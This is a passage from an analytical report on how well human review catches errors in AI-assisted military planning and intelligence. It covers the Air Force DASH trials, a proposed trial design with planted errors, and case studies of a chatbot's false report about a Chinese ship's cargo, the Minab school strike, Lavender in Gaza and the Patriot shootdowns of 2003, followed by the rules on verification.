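Two other details support this reading. General Claude told Breaking Defense that the remedy was to include the right factors in the algorithm. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised one firm's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. One fault therefore caused more than two thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations, which is typical of a missing rule. Invented facts would probably vary more from plan to plan. Some hallucinations may still have occurred, since a battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes generated inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

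An officer who checks each statement against its source will approve the infrared plan, because nothing in it contradicts the sources. Only someone who knows that cloud affects infrared weapons and thinks to ask about it will find the fault. Once the problem is known, a few lines of ordinary code can block infrared weapons under cloud in every later plan, whereas no comparable rule would stop a model from inventing facts.

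### DASH-3: 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, moved on to complete courses of action, which combine an attack or other task with the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance it needs. The problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Seven teams wrote software, and the crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

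The 48 per cent figure is useful because critics and supporters of military AI rarely have a human error rate to compare AI with. However, it comes from crews working outside their normal training, so it does not show that half of all military plans fail. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had done this deliberately. The crews had one hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyber operations, and most members knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use, and the organisers deliberately kept them under pressure.

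People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to succeed. People forgot or misremembered some of it, while the software did not. But the firm with the best tool had prepared the material for it by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and converting the written guidance into a usable form. Part of the tool's 97 per cent score therefore came from human work done before timing began. A crew that had spent the same time turning the briefing into a good checklist might have scored well above 48 per cent. In a real operation, new reports would arrive in whatever form their senders chose, and somebody would have to prepare them quickly.

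An even more important caveat is that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH-3 therefore seems to have been a weak test of the fault that General Claude described in the DASH-2 plans, since a tool that ignored cloud might still have scored 97 per cent.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people's overall performance. Some of the best tool's lead over the other tools may be luck. If each of the seven tools had an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and assessors judged 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent. That much luck can't explain a 49-point gap between software and people, but a headquarters that bought the winner should expect it to do somewhat worse the next time. It would be fairer to compare the tools' average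 score with people's overall score, or the best tool with the best crew.

Ohlund also said that the team observed no hallucinations. Henley's release defines hallucinations broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, the 3 per cent of the best tool's plans that weren't viable should count, so the team was probably looking for something narrower, such as invented units or weapons. The Air Force hasn't published how many outputs the team inspected. If the team inspected 300 and would have recognised every hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or 2 per cent if it would have recognised only half.

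Some tools may have had little opportunity to hallucinate. In *Air Force AI Shortens Targeting & Attack* (Osborn, 2026), officers on the programme mention LLMs and agents, but also machine learning and a lot of ordinary programming. A program that looks up a missile's range in a table doesn't generate the figure, so it can't hallucinate one. Since the Air Force hasn't named the firm behind the best tool, outsiders can't tell how much of its result is evidence about LLMs. The result is still encouraging for grounded planning software, whatever methods it uses.

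### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an event called MASH, which included Space Force personnel. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons or other means to them, and the third built full courses of action. In each run, the three tools came from different firms, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

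Joining tools in sequence can compound their errors. If each of the three tools is right 97 per cent of the time, the final plan is right about 91 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, that falls to about 73 per cent. Errors also become harder to trace, because the third tool may have built a sensible plan around the first tool's mistake. A person who sees only the finished plan would have to check two earlier stages to find it.

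The Air Force hasn't published figures showing whether this happened. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July that the analysis was unfinished and that early trends showed faster decisions. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six in that time with the tool. The Air Force's research lead for the event also reported that the crews produced markedly more and better plans in the second week. By then, the crews had a week's practice and the developers had revised the software based on their comments, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

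Another DASH followed in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Crews did baseline runs and runs with the firms' tools, while Air Force software displayed measurements of each run as it happened. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account released in September, mentions these measurements but gives no error rates.

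The table shows what the Air Force has said about the quality of plans or recommendations in each trial.

| Trial | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | No figure | "On par" with people | No error rate |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | No figure | "On par" with people; about 70% valid for one tool | No error rate |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | 48% viable | 97% viable for the best tool | No error rate |
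| MASH, May 2026 | No figure | No figure | Said to have improved; no figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Outside the United States, Brazilian Air Force analysts are due to write target reports with help from the offline system that Dantas and colleagues built. In the first round, without AI, they rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7 and their own performance at 2, where 1 is perfect. The researchers didn't publish an accuracy score for those reports. Unless they add one, the second round could show that AI makes the work less tiring, but not whether it makes the reports better or worse.

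### Who caught the bad plans?

The 97 and 48 per cent figures compare plans from two sources. Neither figure measures how well a person checks the software's work, even though that check is the safeguard the Air Force says it will keep.

The published figures are compatible with crews reducing, increasing or not changing the number of bad plans that reach the commander. Suppose the best DASH-3 tool produces 100 plans, 3 of them not viable. A crew that approves everything sends the commander 3 bad plans. A crew that catches 2 of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5 good ones sends 93 plans, 1 of them bad. A crew that misses all 3 bad plans, changes 20 good ones and makes 5 of them unviable sends 8 bad plans.

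The third crew is plausible. One DASH-3 participant described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews a good starting point, so people apparently expected to rework them. If the crew's own plans are viable only half the time, its changes could make those outputs worse. Civilian experiments have found the same general pattern, in which teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

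On the other hand, recognising a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one. A battle manager who couldn't devise a route in 19 minutes might see at once that an aircraft would run out of fuel on a proposed route. But this depends on what the person knows. The airman without experience of electronic warfare would probably have had trouble writing a plan that used a jammer, and just as much trouble noticing that the software had misused one.

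Some of the missing data may already exist. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and teamwork in DASH-2, and the final demonstrations measured the quality of decisions made with the tools. If the records show which recommendations people rejected, the Air Force could calculate their detection rate without running another sprint.

### A trial with planted errors

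Measuring error detection properly requires plans with known errors, and *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the material. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines its problem before proposing a plan. Most of the team works at Scale AI. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good answer. Some of these name a specific mistake to avoid, such as presenting a moderately confident attribution as confirmed.

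The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, the models' briefs contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. Of the required items that the briefs missed, about 60 per cent were left out entirely, and under 2 per cent were missed because the content was incorrect or unsupported. These shares come from a rough keyword search that left 28 per cent of cases unclassified, but the difference is large and fits General Claude's account of plans that left out the weather. Omission may therefore be the more common failure, and a trial that planted only invented facts would miss it.

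*MA-Bench* has no human-only results, so a score of 62 per cent can't show whether the models are worse than a military staff. When four qualified planners graded the same items, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judgements that a plan is "viable" may be similarly uncertain, which is a good reason to plant errors nobody would dispute, such as a tanker aircraft that doesn't exist.

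A full trial would compare crews planning alone, the software planning alone, and other crews planning with the software. All would have the same problems and deadline, and assessors would grade the plans blind. Comparing the joint crews with the software alone would show whether people improve the plans, and comparing them with the human-only crews would show whether the software does.

On a separate set of problems, the organisers would insert errors into some of the software's plans before the joint crews saw them. These plans must stay out of the comparison between arms, because they would unfairly lower the joint crews' score. The inserted errors should include invented facts, missing constraints and outdated data, and the organisers should measure the detection rate for each type. They could measure the false alarm rate on the unaltered plans, provided that experts had checked those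 plans for the software's own errors.

The trial would need a large but manageable number of reviews. To measure a detection rate of about 70 per cent to within 5 points either way, it needs roughly 320 chances to catch an error. If 5 per cent of the plans contain an error, the trial needs 6,400 reviews, or 160 for each of 40 officers. At 72 seconds per plan, each officer would work for a little over three hours. The trial would need more reviews if officers differed a lot in skill. Putting errors in half of the plans would cut the total to 640 reviews, but officers would come to expect errors and search much harder than they would at work.

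The software must also stay the same during the trial. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that an operator's presence alone is not oversight. They argue that people can learn how far to rely on a system only if its performance has a defined baseline. In the sprints, developers revised their tools between runs, which is a sensible way to build software but leaves no fixed baseline. Richard and colleagues add that an AI agent with a memory can change from week to week without any update, so the organisers would need to reset the agent before each run.

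Half of the joint crews should work without the software first and half with it first, to separate its effect from the effect of practice. The organisers should include familiar as well as unfamiliar problems, put weather into the data, and publish results for every tool. The Air Force already has much of what it needs, since the July 2026 sprint had baseline runs, runs with AI, and software that measured both. The main additions would be the planted errors and a record of which plans each officer accepted, changed or rejected.

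## Case reports from operations: the Chinese ship, Minab, Gaza and the Patriot

In a real operation nobody keeps a list of the false claims, so the public learns of a failed check only if someone leaks it or the damage is too large to hide. One such leak concerned a chatbot's role in a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

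CNN relied on unnamed sources. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. CNN couldn't find out which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions.

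### From the manifest to the aircraft

The chain began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. No account suggests that this intelligence was wrong. The people who produced it could have noticed that the later report went further if anyone had sent that report back to them, but nobody has said whether anyone did.

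An analyst at Special Operations Command then asked a chatbot about the manifest. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst was better placed to catch the error than anyone later in the chain, because the analyst knew the claim came from a chatbot and had the intelligence on the manifest at hand. A basic check would have been to find the cargo item in the manifest and ask what else it could be used for.

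That check may have needed an expert. Many items used in a nuclear programme, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, also have ordinary industrial uses. An analyst who didn't know this could have read the correct line of the manifest and still found the chatbot's answer convincing.

It's also unclear how much the analyst had read. In most accounts, including Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot brought the sources together. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* instead reports that the analyst gave it the material. If the chatbot found the intercepts, the analyst may never have opened them. If the analyst supplied them, the analyst already had everything needed to check the chatbot's output. A chatbot that could search classified databases was presumably a government system, but a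 former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, so its error rate may not be much different from theirs.

Most accounts call the error a hallucination, and it probably was, but the known facts also fit a bad inference. If the chatbot wrote that the manifest listed centrifuge parts when it listed none, anyone who checked the manifest would have caught the error. If the manifest listed pumps and the chatbot concluded that they were meant for centrifuges, a reader making the same check would have found the pumps and might even have been reassured. To catch that error, someone would have had to question the chatbot's reasoning.

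The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is not known which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. If a supervisor had to release the report, they could have asked to see the evidence about the cargo. Otherwise, the analyst was the only check before it circulated.

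The officers received a familiar kind of document that contained an alarming claim. They could have requested the original intelligence from Hawaii or asked a nuclear specialist whether the identification made sense. But extra readers, like a second reviewer, help little if the same wording convinces them all.

The people who planned the boarding had even less reason to doubt the report. They had to work out where the ship would be, how to get a team aboard and which aircraft to send. Checking that work could expose a poor plan, but it would not show whether the report was right about the cargo.

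Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only shortly before the operation, and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". None of the accounts explains what prompted the closer look. They also don't mention any new intelligence, such as a photograph of the cargo, so someone with the same access could probably have found the error earlier.

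### How reformatting hides where a claim came from

The second use of AI may have done as much as the first to let the error go unnoticed. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a machine wrote it, can see the question, and can ask for the source. A standard report removes these reasons for doubt. According to Ynetnews, decision-makers are used to treating such a document as reliable. That habit made sense when an analyst had to do the research before writing the report, but a chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has done the research.

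Suppose that, at the river crossing, a chatbot answers that the reports "may indicate" an air-defence battery near the bridge, but adds that none of them mentions one. An analyst asks it to put this into report format, and it writes, "An air-defence battery is located near the bridge." A reader of the new sentence can't tell that a chatbot produced the claim, that the claim was uncertain, or that no report mentions a battery. Nobody has published the chatbot's original answer about the ship, so it isn't clear whether it contained similar qualifications.

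Combining sources makes a claim's origin harder to trace. A conclusion based on "signals intelligence and open sources" sounds as if two kinds of evidence agree, even if an intercept gave only the ship's route and a website gave only the name of the company that sent the cargo. Neither would be evidence of a nuclear programme. Readers need to know which source supports which part of the conclusion.

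The press coverage of the incident is a much less dangerous example of the same problem. Many outlets retold CNN's story, so a reader can easily find ten articles that agree but all depend on one account. Details also changed in the retelling. TechRadar's article refers at the top to "nuclear arms on board", a stronger claim than components of a weapons programme. The Indian Express attributes "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different sources, while Israel National News attributes both to one. If journalists can introduce such changes when they retell a published story, a staff that passes a chatbot's claim through several reports probably will too.

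A label identifying a chatbot as the source of the cargo claim would have given the recipients a reason to ask for the manifest, but it would not have shown that the claim was false. Readers may also stop noticing such labels if most reports carry them and most of those reports are accurate.

### Whether the human check worked

The case can be read favourably because people examined the evidence, found the error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. An automatic process without that review would have continued. But the error was caught only at the last available check, after the analyst had passed on a false claim, the recipients had accepted it, and others had based an operation on it, so the case can also be read as a failure of human review.

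Both readings fit the facts, and the choice between them depends largely on why officials looked again. If US forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the check would probably work again, but if one officer happened to be curious, it was luck. Even if the final check is reliable, a staff would probably scrutinise a false claim about an ordinary fuel depot less closely than one that could lead to a confrontation with China, so the unfavourable reading is the better guide to routine reports.

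The late check also carried some risk, because armed personnel and aircraft were already preparing for a confrontation with a Chinese ship. An accident or misunderstanding could have caused a crisis even if nobody had boarded the ship.

Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts trust the tools too readily. This is plausible and fits the finding that wrong suggestions mislead inexperienced radiologists more often than experienced ones. But no account gives this analyst's age, experience or workload. One source also said that such hallucinations were not isolated within the intelligence community, but gave no number.

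Officials have added very little since. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general full access to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter cites press reports and refers to a "potential" hallucination, so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's story. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Officials had told CNN that the US has no single standard for verifying information from AI tools, which makes it harder to say whether the analyst broke a rule.

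### Minab: a warning in the wrong system

At Minab, in southern Iran, the error that the human check missed was in the US targeting database and was not a hallucination. The database listed the site of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Missiles struck the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign. The attack killed an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave the toll as 168 children and 14 adults.

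That description was years out of date. Commercial satellite images from 2017 showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. By 2018 they showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 a US analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database, and the remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

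US commanders may also have received a later warning. The Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) cites an earlier CNN story that they had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly outdated. That warning is unlikely to be the 2019 remark if the remark never reached them. If both accounts are right, a missing link between computer systems explains only part of the failure.

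An officer who compared the target file with the official database would have found that they agreed. To find the error, the officer would have had to look at a recent image or check the date of the database entry. That takes a different skill from spotting an invented sentence. A link from each claim to its source would not have been enough, because it would have led to the same outdated entry.

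AI seems to have affected how carefully people checked the intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg report, says that before the attack, Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some staff at US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, relied heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

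Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that its software had failed. The company said that supplying accurate data and finding flaws in the intelligence were not its job. The officials' account and Palantir's are compatible, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. People who monitor a system with a partner also tend to check less, but their partner is at least supposed to be checking. If both the officials and Palantir are right, no one at Minab was responsible for this check, although some of the staff thought the software was doing it.

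After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. They have already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter, but there are no figures for how many errors they miss. Such functions could compare an old database entry with a new satellite image, but they couldn't have found the 2019 remark unless someone had connected the two systems. They might also encourage the kind of reliance that investigators criticised, although people would have better reason to rely on them.

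How much the AI was to blame is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans. Zee News likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The Pentagon's investigation also identified cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, none of whom reviewed the site before the attack. Speed can't be the whole explanation, since the military had about seven years after the analyst's remark to correct one entry. Maven's most likely contribution was leaving people less time to check and making them think they had less need to.

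No complete official finding has appeared. The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. They were complete within a week and indicated that the US was responsible, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026). In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. The Pentagon had not ordered that review by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate independent investigation was meant to replace it, because a body with no role in the strike needed to investigate.

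The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years. President Trump said in June that it might never be possible to determine fault and that he didn't think the US was to blame. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the White House dismissed its work. How the strike happened was still under investigation at that point, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

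Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still carrying out strikes could have learned from the interviews. In experiments, feedback was one of the few things that made people better at judging when to trust AI, and officers who approve targets don't get that feedback if they aren't allowed to know how an error happened.

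### Gaza: twenty seconds and a disputed list

The best-known claims about Lavender, an Israeli military system, come from six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* published their account in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

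According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after a manual check of several hundred names found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. They said a person then typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's output.

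An error here is a misclassification, in which a real person is given the wrong label. If the 10 per cent rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the officers didn't say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. The rate also depends on who counts as a militant. Some officers said the system marked police and civil defence workers whose behaviour resembled that of militants.

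Checking whether the target is a man finds an error only when the target is not a man. Suppose 10 of 100 names are wrong, and one of those 10 belongs to a woman. The check removes her name, leaving 9 wrong names out of 99, so the share of wrong names falls from 10 to 9.1 per cent. A civilian man who has the same name as a militant, or who uses a militant's old phone, passes the check.

The time limit was partly a choice. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 12,300 hours, or a little over two weeks for 100 officers working eight hours a day. That is a lot of work during a war, but an army the size of Israel's could have done it. The approval process, as the officers describe it, gave little priority to finding the machine's errors.

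The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Written rules are weak evidence of how analysts worked at the busiest point of a war, but the six unnamed officers who gave the account may not have seen every unit. Records of how long each review took and how many names analysts rejected could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

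These claims seem to conflict with the experiments in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from AI, but the settings were very different. The researchers asked for an individual judgement, while the officers said the army had already endorsed Lavender's list and wanted targets quickly. A person who would distrust the system in a survey might still approve its output under those conditions.

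### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence showed the danger of having people supervise a machine with very little time long before LLMs. The Patriot is a US Army missile system whose software tracks objects in the air, classifies them and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

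In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The crew sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and believed the object was heading for them. The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew's training had covered generic threats instead of how to recognise a false alarm. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor view of what other units could see. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

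In the second case, the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre explains that a headquarters ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The order was meant to prepare for a decision on whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a mass missile attack, in which operators would have no time to question each track. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very rare classification error was likely to occur eventually. The board recommended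 giving operators more oversight and control.

In the inquiries' accounts, the crews' trust in the machine was closer to an instruction than to a weakness of individual operators. The crews did what their training had prepared them to do, and their display gave them little evidence against the machine. The British crew tried an independent check, but the Tornado didn't reply, most likely because its equipment was faulty. The only other evidence available to the crew therefore seemed to confirm the software's label, so it isn't clear that the crew showed automation bias as defined so far.

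### Comparing the cases

| Case | Type of error | Time available | Access to sources | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | False claim by a chatbot, probably a hallucination | Unknown, but enough to circulate a report and launch aircraft | The analyst had intelligence on the manifest; recipients had a standard report | Officials, shortly before the boarding |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated data | Years to correct the database; reportedly minutes for much of the work on target lists | Recent images existed; the analyst's remark was in an unlinked tool | Nobody before the strike, although an analyst had noticed changes in 2019 |
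| Lavender, from 2023 | Misclassified people | About 20 seconds per name, according to officers; the military says analysts examine each target | Officers say nobody required them to open the raw intelligence | Unknown |
| Patriot, 2003 | Misclassified aircraft, and a missile that didn't exist | About a minute for the Tornado | A radar display and poor links to other units | Nobody before the missiles launched |

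Going back to the evidence seems to have mattered more than how much time people had. The ship is the only case in which someone is known to have done so before it was too late. People there had time to question the report when it arrived, but apparently didn't until the operation was about to begin. At Minab, reviewers had years and still missed the error. Only the Patriot crews clearly had too little time to investigate. Four cases can only suggest this pattern, but it is consistent with the argument for spending checking time on sources instead of on the machine's wording.

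It also helped that the operation against the ship was slow and reversible. A commander can recall a boarding party but not a Patriot missile. If the false report had led to a missile strike on a warehouse, the same doubt might have arisen only after the launch.

People have made very similar mistakes without AI. In 1993, the US accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the belief that it was a Yugoslav military supply agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that databases had not recorded the embassy's move to a new address, and that one officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The embassy bombing closely resembles Minab. It is therefore hard to argue that AI created these errors, but AI may give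 people more reports and targets to check and less time for each.

### Errors that never become cases

All four cases became public because something dramatic happened. News stories don't get written about an invented sentence that an analyst deletes before sending a summary, or a false one that stays unnoticed in a file for years. Errors of these two kinds probably far outnumber the reported ones. The deleted sentences suggest that human review can catch hallucinations, while the unnoticed ones suggest that it often fails to.

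Suppose a military's AI tools produce 1,000 false claims in a year. Analysts catch 990 before circulation, nine end up in reports that nobody acts on, and one nearly causes an armed boarding. Another military's tools produce 20 false claims. Analysts catch five, 14 remain in the files, and one nearly causes a boarding. The first military's analysts catch 99 per cent of false claims and the second's catch 25 per cent, but a newspaper would report one incident in each case.

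Some errors are also harder to discover than others. The Minab strike killed many children in a building that anyone could identify as a school, and weapons analysts could examine the missile fragments. If a strike kills one man whom a system has wrongly classified as a militant, the attacker may record him as a militant and the strike as a success, which would make the system look more accurate than it is.

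The people who tell reporters about these incidents also have interests. An official who dislikes the rapid adoption of AI has a reason to say that a near miss almost started a war. Someone who approved a target may prefer to blame the software, and its maker may prefer to blame the data. These interests are a reason to want documents as well as interviews, though they don't make the accounts false, and several of the accounts agree on important points.

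The senators asked the inspectors general to find out whether there had been other significant, undisclosed failures. A random sample of AI-assisted reports would be even more useful, because investigators could trace each factual claim to its source and compare the released reports with the analysts' drafts. They would find errors that people had removed before release and others that nobody had noticed.

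## Rules, interviews and user surveys: how checking is organised in practice

A rule on military AI can require a check, in which someone compares a claim with its sources. It can also require only an approval, in which someone with authority agrees to act on the claim, perhaps without reading the sources. Most published rules cover who must approve an action in more detail than how anyone should check the information behind it.

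### What the written rules require

The best-known US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An officer who orders a strike because of a false report has still exercised judgement, so the rule can be met without checking the report's sources. It also barely applies to a chatbot that summarises intelligence, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI as such or set specific tests for it.

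A revision of the directive is either overdue or unpublished. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. Press coverage of a congressional hearing on 16 September still treated the 2023 version as in force. The new version may not add any checks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But his examples were mine-hunting and missile defence, which concern how much autonomy to allow a fast weapon rather than how to verify a written report.

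The June memorandum also rescinded a 2024 national security memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carried a warning saying so. The rule was weak, because an analyst who added a paragraph could argue that the report no longer relied solely on AI, but it dealt directly with lost provenance. The White House ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, standard testing methods within 120 days, and a classified annex. Any of these could contain a replacement for the labelling rule. No public guidance on AI-generated intelligence seems to have followed CNN's September story about the Chinese ship.

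US targeting doctrine comes closer to requiring a source check. The last publicly available version, from 2018, separates vetting, in which intelligence specialists assess whether the information supporting a target is accurate, from validation, in which staff confirm that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law. Vetting is suited to catching an invented command post, but it can fail if the specialists check the target against an outdated database, as probably happened at Minab.

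The Pentagon revised this doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the new text and reported on it in a story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions, and envisions a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This assurance covers human approval, but not what the person has read before giving it.

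Intelligence agencies have stricter rules on sources. US directives 203 and 206, both from 2015, require analysts to cite their sources, describe how credible they are, explain uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own judgements. These rules make checking possible, but they don't require a second person to open every source before a report goes out. An LLM can also appear to comply by citing a document that doesn't support the claim. And the directives cover finished analysis, so a quick report on a ship's cargo may fall outside them.

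The law of armed conflict imposes the broadest duty to check. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The law prescribes no method, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. An officer who approves a target without opening the linked intercepts probably hasn't done everything feasible if there were ten minutes to decide, but may have if there were only 20 seconds. This gives a headquarters an incentive to generate more targets than its staff can examine, because careful verification then becomes less feasible and the law requires less of it. The best reply is that a strike on a fixed building can usually wait,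 so the headquarters has chosen to be short of time.

Britain has ratified the protocol, so the duty to verify binds its forces directly. According to an article on AI and targeting in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine gives a commander a legal adviser, who considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser, who considers whether to carry it out. Both start from the facts in the target file. If a model has invented the three phone calls that identify a house as a command post, both advisers could reason soundly and still treat an ordinary house as a command post.

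NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its defence ministers agreed in 2021, require clear human responsibility and call for applications that people can understand and trace. The verification they mention applies to the whole application, not to each sentence it produces.

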